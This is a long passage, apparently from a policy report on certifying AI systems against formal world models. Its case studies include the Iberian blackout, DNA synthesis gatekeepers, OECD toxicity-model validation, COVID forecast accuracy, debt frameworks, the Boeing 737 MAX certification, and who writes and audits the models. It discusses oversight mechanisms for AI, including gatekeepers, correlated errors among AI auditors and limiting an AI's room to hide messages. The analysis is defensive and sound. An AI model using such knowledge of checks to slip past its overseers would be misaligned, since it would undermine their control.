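Under the 1958 Agreement, as registered by the United Nations (1959), a state that applies a regulation may keep its own national rules but must also accept approvals that other parties grant under the regulation, which is a form of joint acceptance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked during the negotiations whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities would also bind a state that only receives an approval. The British representative explained that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A receiving state therefore relies on another government's judgement of a simulator that its own experts may never examine.

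Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and they have six months, until late January 2027, to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. A state can also accept the regulation's adoption but decline to apply it.

The global technical regulation has wider political support but weaker obligations. GlobalAutoRegs records that China, the EU, Russia and the United States voted for it, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote in Geneva did not itself change any national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start adopting all or part of the text into its own rules, and can give written notice if it finds that it cannot. China said during the negotiations that its national regulation would build on the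 global draft and add more detailed provisions.

Guidance on how to interpret the rules went to the forum in November and should go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working group has also asked for authority to prepare further amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The group put off deciding whether animals count as road users. The draft already lists animal behaviours among the things a system may have to deal with, but some experts wondered whether a broader definition would require a car to respond to insects.

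Rival powers have agreed on how a manufacturer should argue that its simulator is credible. They have not adopted a common simulator, and those outside the 1958 Agreement do not have to recognize each other's approvals. This gives some reason to hope that these states could agree on a procedure for validating the world models used in guaranteed-safe AI, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept the contents of a single model.

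### The day the voltage rose

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI often cite power grids, which are a good example because engineers designed them, measure them constantly and understand their physics. Even so, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025.

An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the grid operators' association, published a factual report that October describing a cascade in which rising voltage disconnected generators and the loss of those generators raised the voltage further. No blackout in continental Europe's connected grid had happened this way before.

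Voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid, whereas frequency is nearly the same everywhere. Long high-voltage lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage, and generators or other equipment have to hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

In the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the grid. Operators calmed the swings by measures such as cutting exports to France and connecting more lines, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran with a fixed ratio of real to reactive power and did not respond to the rise.

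Then plants in the south began to disconnect. Some had been absorbing reactive power, and when they stopped, the voltage rose again and protective devices disconnected more plants. The full collapse came less than half a minute after the first large disconnection. The panel's final report in 2026 attributed the blackout to several interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control.

If an AI controller had been running that grid with a certificate covering only frequency, like the one in the earlier inertia example, its proof would have covered the sudden loss of 3 GW. The first wave of disconnections was somewhat more than 2 GW, so for several seconds events would have stayed within what the model covered. Frequency monitoring would have given no reason to reject the model while the dangerous quantity was rising.

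The assumption about losses would have been the more serious error. The frequency model treats a disconnection as a chance event with a fixed maximum size. In Iberia, each loss made the next more likely, until far more than 3 GW of generation had disconnected. To stay sound without representing voltage, the model would have had to allow for the loss of nearly all the generation in Spain and Portugal, and no controller could pass a test that included such a loss.

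Even the fallback was based on the wrong model. When frequency drops, automatic devices disconnect some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. They began doing so during the collapse, as they should have, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The equations for voltage are as well established as those for frequency. To catch the problem, a model would also have needed details of the equipment that were hard to know: how each plant controlled its reactive power, at what voltage its protection would act, and what thousands of small solar installations were doing. Some plants disconnected before the voltage on the transmission grid had reached its limit. Even months afterwards, the panel had trouble getting complete records from plant owners. Dickson's point about the initial conditions of molecules also applies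 to equipment settings.

Even with incomplete records, a cautious modeller could have built a model in which any plant with unknown settings might disconnect as soon as the voltage left a narrow band. A gatekeeper using this model might well have found no safe plan for that midday with the equipment then running, and operators would have had to bring on more plants able to hold the voltage down. This caution would have cost money on many days when nothing was going to go wrong, but it would have been right that day, provided the model included voltage.

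### Where physical certificates look feasible

The best candidates are systems in which a few measurable quantities set a firm limit on the harm. Heating a tank, filling a reservoir and charging a battery all qualify, because the energy or mass must enter through inlets that an inspector can count. A robot arm in a fenced cell with a hard limit on its motion also qualifies. These systems also tend to have a safe way to stop, and an outsider with instruments, including a foreign inspector if allowed in, can check them in an afternoon.

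The physical part of aircraft collision avoidance is nearly as well suited to modeling, because motion over 30 seconds is easy to bound and aircraft report their positions to each other. The certificate should include an explicit assumption that pilots respond in time and follow the advice, since the proof cannot guarantee that they will.

Modeling a single substation, or an isolated network with known equipment, seems feasible now. A national grid is harder to model than it looks from its equations, because the model has to include frequency, voltage and power swings together, along with the protection settings of plants that belong to hundreds of owners. Collecting those settings is administrative work, but it would probably improve the model's validity more than any advance in theorem proving.

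Road traffic is a poor candidate for a general guarantee because physics does not usefully bound how other road users behave, and an allowance wide enough to cover everything they might do would prevent the car from driving at all. Narrower guarantees may work, such as a proof that a vehicle can always stop within the range of its sensors, because physics does bound braking. Weather is an even worse candidate for any certificate lasting more than a few days. Its laws are well known, but small errors in the measured starting state grow until the only forecast range certain to contain the actual weather covers almost everything the season can produce.

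## Models of living things and of societies

Living things obey the same physics as reservoirs and power lines, but they seldom have a single measurable quantity, like a reservoir's water level, that sets a firm limit on the harm. Societies are even harder to model, because people can find out what a model predicts and behave differently. Governments still rely on models of toxic chemicals, epidemics and public debt, and there are records of how well some of them have performed.

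### Proving that a DNA machine is safe

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence entered on a computer. Researchers use such machines to develop medicines, but biosecurity specialists worry that someone could use one to make a pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should work only with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example of a system that rejects any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. They describe its world model only as "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

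That phrase covers much of medicine. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He estimated that about 40% of the RNA in people is still unidentified. Researchers had recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and nobody really knew what it did. He added that the predictions would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

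Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate both of them, for years of simulated time. The most advanced cell simulation he could cite, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Somebody would also have to measure the body's starting state, and when scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also doubts that a weaker, probabilistic guarantee would help much, since a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is still dangerous.

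He expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped with models. The software proofs of 2026 fit that expectation. They relied on formal descriptions of processors, and no comparable description of a human cell exists.

Ammann's rule for viruses needs no such simulation. A synthesis machine would refuse any sequence that could help a virus enter human cells, regardless of what would happen afterwards.

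Because this rule would also block some gene therapies and drugs, Ammann sketches a less restrictive version. Researchers would prepare an antibody against each protein that the rule flags, and the machine would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody is possible. Clinics could make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring system would look for outbreaks. This would let more therapies through, but the safety argument would then depend on how fast clinics and health authorities respond. That response would need its own model, which would probably be no easier to build than a model of proteins. Ammann says the whole plan is too hard for current capabilities.

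Her rule also leaves out harms that do not involve a virus entering human cells, such as poisons and diseases of crops and livestock. A certificate based on the rule alone would not meet Dalrymple and colleagues' specification, which includes toxic substances. Each additional kind of harm would need its own conservative test, and each test would block some useful products.

Omohundro assumes that something like a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences and that a gatekeeper compares each request with the list. He says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine that works out for itself which sequences are safe. The world model then has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, which is an engineering problem. No proof covers the board's decisions about what is dangerous.

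| Proposal | What the world model has to cover | What the machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a sequence is harmful | How molecules cause disease | Harmful sequences only, if the predictions are right |
| Block anything that could help a virus enter human cells | How proteins interact at the cell surface | Some useful therapies as well |
| Make only approved sequences | The machine and possible tampering | Everything the board has not approved |

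The approved list is the only one of these that looks feasible soon, but it would slow research, which often involves sequences nobody has made before. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which amounts to a list of forbidden sequences. Such a list would hinder research far less, but it would cover only known dangers, and states might be unwilling to share it.

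Dickson points out that even in the simplest version, the proof describes a design, so a buyer or foreign inspector has to establish that the actual machine matches it, down to the circuits. That could mean obtaining the full design documents and taking the machine apart, which might itself create security problems.

### An international test for toxicity models

Regulators in many countries already accept models that answer a narrower biological question, whether a chemical is likely to be toxic. A structure–activity relationship model predicts a property of a substance from the structure of its molecules. The predictions can reduce the need for experiments, including experiments on animals. In November 2004 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on the information that should accompany such a model when a regulator considers it. The OECD's *Principles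 for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items:

1. **A defined endpoint.** The developer states exactly what the model predicts and which experiment it stands in for, because different experiments on the same property can give different results.
2. **An unambiguous algorithm.** Other people need to be able to reproduce the predictions. The OECD notes that companies do not always publish their algorithms, and that nobody can then establish the model's performance independently.
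3. **A defined domain of applicability.** The developer states the kinds of structure, physical properties and mechanisms for which the predictions are reliable.
4. **Measures of fit, robustness and predictivity.** How well a model fits the data used to build it is a separate matter from how well it predicts other substances, and the regulator needs to know both.
5. **A mechanistic interpretation, if possible.** The developer explains why the structure should have the predicted effect. A model without an explanation may still be useful.

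Regulators learned from experience that a valid model can still make an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check on each prediction. The assessor has to decide whether the input was correct, whether the substance falls within the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether the result suits the regulatory purpose.

Suppose a model was built from data on alcohols and ethers with molecular weights between 50 and 300, and a company uses it to argue that a new pesticide ingredient is harmless. The ingredient has a molecular weight of 220, which is in range, but it belongs to a different chemical class and is therefore outside the model's domain. The assessor should normally disregard the prediction, however good the model's record. The OECD allows justified exceptions, for instance where no experiment is technically possible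 and the regulator still needs a number.

Some of these models search a molecule for fragments associated with a toxic effect. If the search finds nothing, the substance may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment missing from the model's data, which is a chemical version of the unmodelled effect. Under the OECD's guidance, assessors should be especially careful with negative results of this kind. A gatekeeper could go further and automatically refuse any molecule with a fragment that isn't in the model's data. That would make the model more cautious but still not provably sound, because known fragments can combine in ways the data doesn't cover.

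The framework is a good precedent for agreeing on how to examine a biological model, but it leaves the decision to each authority. Assessors rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, and can weight the items to fit their own country's rules. Two governments can therefore complete the same checklist for the same prediction and reach different conclusions. Some of the experts who prepared the framework wanted guidance on measuring how well a model predicts new substances, but the final version has none because scientists do not agree on how to measure this. This is a serious gap for a safety certificate, which always concerns cases that have not happened yet.

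Regulators also seldom rely on a model alone. Assessors generally combine a model's predictions with experimental data, according to *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* from COM, a UK advisory committee on chemicals that damage genes. The OECD had 38 members when it published the framework, and neither China nor Russia was among them, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether rival states would agree.

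### A bank whose customers may do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid predicting people by modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover. The usefulness of the result depends on how large the set has to be.

Suppose an AI system decides how much cash a small bank keeps, and the bank lends out the rest. The bank has 1,000 customers with $1,000 each. The specification requires the chance of running out of cash on any given day to be below 1 in 10 million.

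| What the model lets customers do in a day | Cash the bank must keep | Money left to lend |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance of withdrawing everything, independently of the others | $30,000 | $970,000 |
| Up to a fifth of them withdraw everything | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Anything | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The last model is certainly sound, but it is too conservative to use because it rules out any bank that makes loans.

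Under the first model, the bank can lend almost everything because customers' independent choices average out. About ten customers withdraw their money on a typical day, and more than 30 on fewer than one day in 10 million. But customers can all hear the same rumour. If a rumour sends a third of them to the bank on one day in 1,000, the bank will run out of cash about once every three years, compared with the model's estimate of less than once in 27,000 years.

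The middle model would still hold in many smaller scares, but someone has to justify the figure of one fifth. The bank's records might support it for ordinary years. The bank could also enforce it by limiting withdrawals, though customers who can't withdraw their savings might reasonably call that a harm too.

Ammann concedes much of this and considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on individual choices that do not reliably average out. The bank is a borderline case because withdrawals average out except during a panic.

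She also rules out chatbots, because natural language is so open that she considers a formal definition of safe conversation intractable. Dickson notes that someone who gets an answer from a chatbot might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone in the world, so the modeller does not know whose mind to include in the model. Misinformation is also hard to define, because a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

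For some tasks, Ammann suggests a way to limit an AI system's influence on people without modelling them. Suppose a company wants the cheapest delivery schedule that meets certain conditions, and the AI system has to prove that its schedule is cheaper than every other schedule that meets them. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence and no room to hide a message. If eight schedules were equally cheap, the choice among them could carry three bits. This method works only for problems with a formal definition of a correct answer, which excludes most conversation. The company also still needs a world model to predict how the lorries will affect traffic.

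### When people learn what the model says

A model of people can be accurate for years, then fail because somebody acts on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot safely predict a new policy's effects from patterns in past economic data, because people developed their habits under the old policy and will change them under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

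The classic case is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected, according to this invented rule, in percent:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades people have expected inflation of 2%, although the actual figure has varied. An economist who overlooks expectations will find a simpler rule in the data:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

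The simpler rule fits every past year perfectly. The government uses it to choose a policy of 6% inflation, which should reduce unemployment to 3%. At first it does. Then people come to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. More data from the earlier decades could not have exposed the mistake, because expectations had never changed in that time.

Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals, knowledge and constraints, and to work out from these how people would respond to each policy. Economists have since built many such models, but still argue about whether these deeper features stay the same when policy changes.

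The bank has the same problem. Suppose its records show that no more than 5% of customers have ever withdrawn their money on any one day, but throughout that time the bank kept 40% of deposits in cash. An AI system with a certificate based on those records cuts the cash to 10%. Customers hear about it, and at the next rumour of trouble 30% of them want their money. The records were accurate, but they described customers who had good reason to feel safe. Drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars are another example.

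A set of behaviours can remain valid under the Lucas critique if it includes what people would do after a policy change. Modellers cannot get evidence for this from before the change, so they have to widen the set or introduce the policy gradually and watch what happens. Joint acceptance by several states would make the problem worse, because each state would want to read the model first, and the more people know the model, the more of them can plan around it.

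### How often the COVID-19 forecasts were right

Epidemics depend on both biology and behaviour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of US deaths to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared archive that let researchers compare the teams' stated uncertainty with what happened. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Each forecast was for one to four weeks ahead and came with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the eventual number of deaths 95% of the time.

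| Forecast, for the 50 states | How often the 95% interval contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| Model with the highest coverage | 93% |
| Ensemble, which combined the eligible models | 90% |
| Baseline, which projected last week's deaths forward | 88% |
| Median of all 28 | 79% |
| Model with the lowest coverage | 31% |

Only three of the 28 models reached 90% coverage. The median model missed 21% of the time, about four times as often as it should have. The baseline did better than most of the others on this measure, although it didn't model an epidemic and based its range only on past week-to-week changes in deaths. Coverage measures only whether ranges contain the outcome as often as claimed, and a forecaster can achieve that with ranges too wide to be of much use. On a score that also rewards narrow ranges, the ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline.

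The models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In some waves, including one in North Dakota and one in Florida, even the ensemble's intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Forecasts of cases, which react sooner than deaths to a change in the epidemic, did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts. The share of 95% intervals that contained the reported number fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's intervals for most places, even one week ahead.

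The forecasters' task was exceptionally hard because the virus was new, governments kept changing their policies, and states sometimes corrected their figures weeks later. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths explicitly assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues also note that a forecast may influence what people do, as the Lucas critique would suggest.

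The probabilities stated in a certificate need to be tested too. A verifier that treated the median model's intervals as sound 95% of the time would underestimate the rate of misses by a factor of four. Even if the ensemble's miss rate had never risen above 10%, the guarantee that ten successive forecasts would all hold would be only 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. The rate did rise above 10% during the waves, when an error would have mattered most.

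The ensemble was the only forecast that beat the baseline in every location, which is a reason for states to combine models from several countries instead of choosing one. But an ensemble merges its models into a single forecast, while a safety proof would have to hold under each model separately. These models' forecasts differed so much that few policies would meet that requirement.

### Two debt frameworks with one form

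China and the Western-led lending institutions are a rare case of rivals using much the same model of a social system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have a joint framework for judging whether a low-income country can keep up with its debts. Analysts project the debt several years ahead, repeat the projection with shocks such as a fall in exports, compare the results with thresholds, and rate the country's risk of debt distress.

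The core of any such projection is a short formula for public debt as a share of the economy:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + deficit

r is the interest rate and g the growth rate, both after inflation, and the deficit excludes interest payments. Suppose an invented country, borrowing to build a railway, has debt of 50% of its annual output, a deficit of 3% of output a year and an interest rate of 2%. After ten years, its debt reaches 59% of output if the economy grows by 6% a year, and 74% if it grows by 3%. With a threshold of 65%, the country passes only if the model assumes the faster growth.

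In April 2019 China's Ministry of Finance published its own *Debt Sustainability Framework for Participating Countries of the Belt and Road Initiative* (2019), which covers countries in China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The ministry took most of the framework from the IMF and the World Bank, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, in *China’s New Debt Sustainability Framework Is Largely Borrowed from the World Bank*. In 2023 China added a *Debt Sustainability Framework for Market Access Countries* (2023), for governments that can borrow on financial markets. The IMF also treats these countries separately.

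The common form did not settle the argument about the loans. When the first framework came out, BusinessLIVE's *China in bid to allay fears of debt risk* (2019) reported that Western governments tended to think the programme left poor countries with debts they could not sustain. China said it was not trying to trap anyone. Such disputes are largely about the numbers that go into the formula, such as how much growth a railway will bring.

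The two sides can also disagree about what a rating means. *More refutations of ‘China debt-trap’ allegations*, by the Citizens Party, an Australian party that takes China's side, quotes China's finance minister, Liu Kun. He said that a country at high risk of debt distress, or even already in it, does not automatically have unsustainable debt in the long term. The article adds that lenders need not refuse such a country credit and must always use judgement.

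Outsiders have trouble checking even the basic facts about the Belt and Road Initiative. World Bank economists who tried to estimate its effect on borrowers had no comprehensive data on the investments or loan terms, so they had to assume how much countries would borrow and on what terms (Bandiera and Tsiropoulos, 2020, *A Framework to Assess Debt Sustainability under the Belt and Road Initiative*).

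A lender can tolerate this much disagreement because the rating only informs its decision, but a gatekeeper must either approve the railway loan or block it. If two states shared the formula and the threshold but used their own growth rates, one would certify the loan and the other would reject it, and both calculations would be correct. They could agree to require a proof that holds at both growth rates, but then the more pessimistic state would always decide the outcome, and the railway loan would be blocked.

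## Who would write the models and who would audit them

Every number in a world model for AI certification could cause a dispute like the one over growth rates in the debt formula. To decide whom to trust with what, it helps to separate five jobs:

- The *author* writes the variables, equations and ranges.
- The *data supplier* provides the measurements behind them.
- The *auditor* looks for errors and omissions.
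- The *accepting authority* decides that certificates issued against the model count, and answers for that decision.
- The *maintainer* corrects the model and tells everyone who relies on it.

An engineering firm might write a model of the power grid, with the grid operator supplying the data, a university laboratory auditing the model and the energy regulator accepting it. Suppose the model's minimum of 2 seconds for inertia turns out to be wrong. The firm may have misread the records, the operator may have left out the windiest months, or a power station may have closed without anyone telling the maintainer. If one company does all five jobs, a single mistaken belief can go uncorrected at every stage, and something similar happened with an airliner.

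### The assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when either of two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

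Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, lists Boeing's assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft models, in line with FAA guidance. On that basis it rated a mistaken activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

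Boeing tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, a faulty sensor also makes the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator received none of these alarms. Like the reservoir model without the storm drain, Boeing's analysis omitted a causal pathway, here from the sensor through the alarms to the pilots' attention.

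Three crews then faced the real combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, switched off the motor, tried it again, switched it off for good and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft, on 29 October 2018, countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died.

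### Who had reviewed it

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities including China's, found that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals for the aircraft to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the reviewers did not object in principle. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Some engineers in the FAA's oversight office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft, and the reviewers heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff acting for the FAA.

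Boeing also extended MCAS during development from high-speed turns to low-speed flight, which made it much more aggressive. Pilots then reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that nobody had adequately reviewed, updated or validated the design assumptions. The final pilots' manual also left out information about MCAS that had been in the draft, so the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the system.

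Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, takes this as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed less than five months apart.

### Foreign regulators make their own assessments

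A 2008 agreement lets the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) streamline their checks of each other's approvals, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. EASA had been reducing its involvement in aircraft that the FAA approved. After the crashes, EASA insisted on its own "additional and broader independent review" of the MAX, which covered more than the parts Boeing had redesigned. Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* called this a break with convention.

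EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that a team of 20 had worked on the Boeing 737 Max for almost 20 months, Airport Technology reported. If they all worked full time, that is about 33 person-years for one aircraft. The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reported that Ky also announced closer independent review of future US, Canadian and Brazilian designs. He warned that this would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

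The two agencies still work together. In 2026 an FAA official quoted by Euronext expected EASA to validate two new versions of the MAX at the same time as the FAA or very soon afterwards. Europe could rely on the FAA for some of the work and repeat the parts it doubted, because it had enough engineers and test pilots. A country without such experts can only choose whose judgement to accept, and many countries would be in that position with a world model.

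### Candidates for each job

| Candidate | What it could do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI system | Supply data about its own system | Gains from a lenient model |
| AI systems | Draft models and search for counterexamples | Cannot answer for a mistake |
| Domain experts | Write models and notice what is missing | Scarce, and often employed by the industry |
| National institutes | Audit, and advise their own regulator | Answer to one government |
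| Standards bodies | Agree on what evidence a model needs | Slow, and usually without laboratories |
| New international agency | Keep the official versions and announce corrections | Would need money, staff and access from states |

Developers are the hardest group to replace and also the riskiest to rely on. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency has to test the shuttle in rare and dangerous situations, which usually requires simulation, and the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own. The agency may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is robust or performs well only under conditions the vendor selected. The brief therefore calls for independence both in who runs a test and in who sets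 its conditions.

One proposal for the United States is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop shared evaluation methods while the agencies for each sector define the operating conditions. The same division would suit formal world models, since measurement specialists don't need to know how a hospital works. An international agency would probably be most useful maintaining a common register of versions and corrections, which states might accept well before they let a foreign body approve their power grids.

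### What ARIA proposed

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes that AI systems and domain experts write the models together. The AI systems would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, and propose corrections where the data are inconsistent. Teams of humans would then audit the models, because each model is the "root of trust" for the whole certification.

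Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In October 2024 Dalrymple's programme invited social scientists to develop ways for affected people to deliberate about this. One tool it mentions is a curve, already familiar in nuclear safety and aviation, that relates the number of deaths in an accident to how often such accidents may happen. For example, a society might tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills a hundred or more only once in a million years. The programme later funded six teams. It also required open licences for its modelling tools, which would let a foreign auditor inspect the tools as well as the model. It hoped these tools would become the platform for what Dalrymple's 2025 call for proposals described as a "global assurance mechanism", through which many parties could check claims about AI systems.

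By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the £18 million effort to adapt AI models to this work, because AI was progressing faster than expected, and had moved the money into tools. Ammann writes in her revised thesis that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show people hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples, so that a small team can audit the output of a much larger number of agents.

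In her thesis, Ammann also asks how someone who did not produce a proof can rely on it. A regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the installed system, and may need to check it without seeing confidential information. Ammann points to research on supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, and says that both need further work before they fit this problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. It could show that a controller is safe in a secret model of a country's grid, but a foreign government would need other evidence that the model resembles the grid.

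### What an auditor can check

In the reservoir example, an auditor can go through the assumptions one by one, ask what supports each, and walk around the site looking for pipes that are not on the drawings. As the 737 MAX suggests, the auditor can also pick a single fault and trace everything it would cause, including what the operators would see and hear.

An auditor can also check the data by measuring a sample again with different instruments and looking for missing time periods. Reading the model cannot replace these checks. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis warns that even a fully transparent model of something like crime can encode bias in its parameters or structure in ways that are hard to notice.

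An auditor can best test *predictions on unseen cases* by holding back some records until the model's author has committed to predictions. If the model correctly bounds the water level in 20 withheld storms, that is good evidence against a gross error. But even if the storms are independent and representative, the result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than about 14% of such storms.

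Finally, an auditor can try to *break the model*. For example, an AI system can search for plans that the model approves but that a separate, more detailed simulator predicts will cause a flood. Each disagreement gives the auditor a specific case to investigate at the site. The simulator must be developed independently of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a learned model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast in the wet, and then scores well when developers test it in the same model.

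An audit has little effect unless somebody can act on it. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a commentary on the HAI brief, lists questions that a deployer should be able to answer, including where the model stops being reliable, who approved the evidence, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

### When the model is too long to read

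Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. An expert who carefully reads 200 lines an hour would need a little over three weeks to read them. AI agents could easily write a model of a million lines, which would take the same expert nearly three years to read. The agents would probably have replaced the model by then.

An auditor who read a random 5% of the model's lines would find a common kind of error but would probably miss a single wrong number. They also couldn't be relied on to notice a missing pathway, because it isn't written on any line.

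A better approach is to avoid relying on the long model. Suppose AI agents write a detailed simulation of how water moves through the reservoir, but the certificate rests on a one-page model that says only how fast the level can rise. The auditors then need to check only the short model. They can use the simulation to search for situations that contradict it, and an error in the simulation would waste their time but not make the certificate false. This works where the short model's limit is tight enough to be useful. If the limit is too loose, the problem of over-caution returns.

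AI systems can also audit the long model and report suspected errors for people to confirm. If a system reports none, the auditors need to know how many of the errors in a flawed model it would have found. They could test this by planting errors in the model. If the system catches 45 of 50 planted errors, it is probably good at finding errors of that kind. However, the planted errors are only ones that somebody thought of, so the auditors learn little about how well the system finds others.

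An accepting authority could also refuse any model its auditors cannot explain. This would exclude some accurate models, but it would give authors a strong reason to write shorter ones.

### Would the auditors miss the same things?

If two auditors each miss 10% of serious errors, independently of each other, both will miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 10%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such independence holds for computer programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

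The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer has limited precision. Others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

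The experiment used student programmers and one small program. It shows that working separately from the same starting point is not enough to justify multiplying the error rates. A second opinion could still be useful, since most failures affected only one version of the program.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence about AI systems. It compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were older models answering test questions, so the figure doesn't apply directly to audits. But AI systems still learn from much the same text, so switching to a different system will not reveal a hazard that is missing from the scientific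 literature.

The risk is greatest if copies of one AI system write the world model, propose the plans and audit both. Using systems from different companies should help somewhat. Instruments, site visits and people who operate the equipment would probably help more, because they provide information that none of the AI systems had. Auditors from a rival state will have read the same journals, but they have a different motive, which may lead them to question assumptions that the model writer's colleagues would let pass.

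### What exists now

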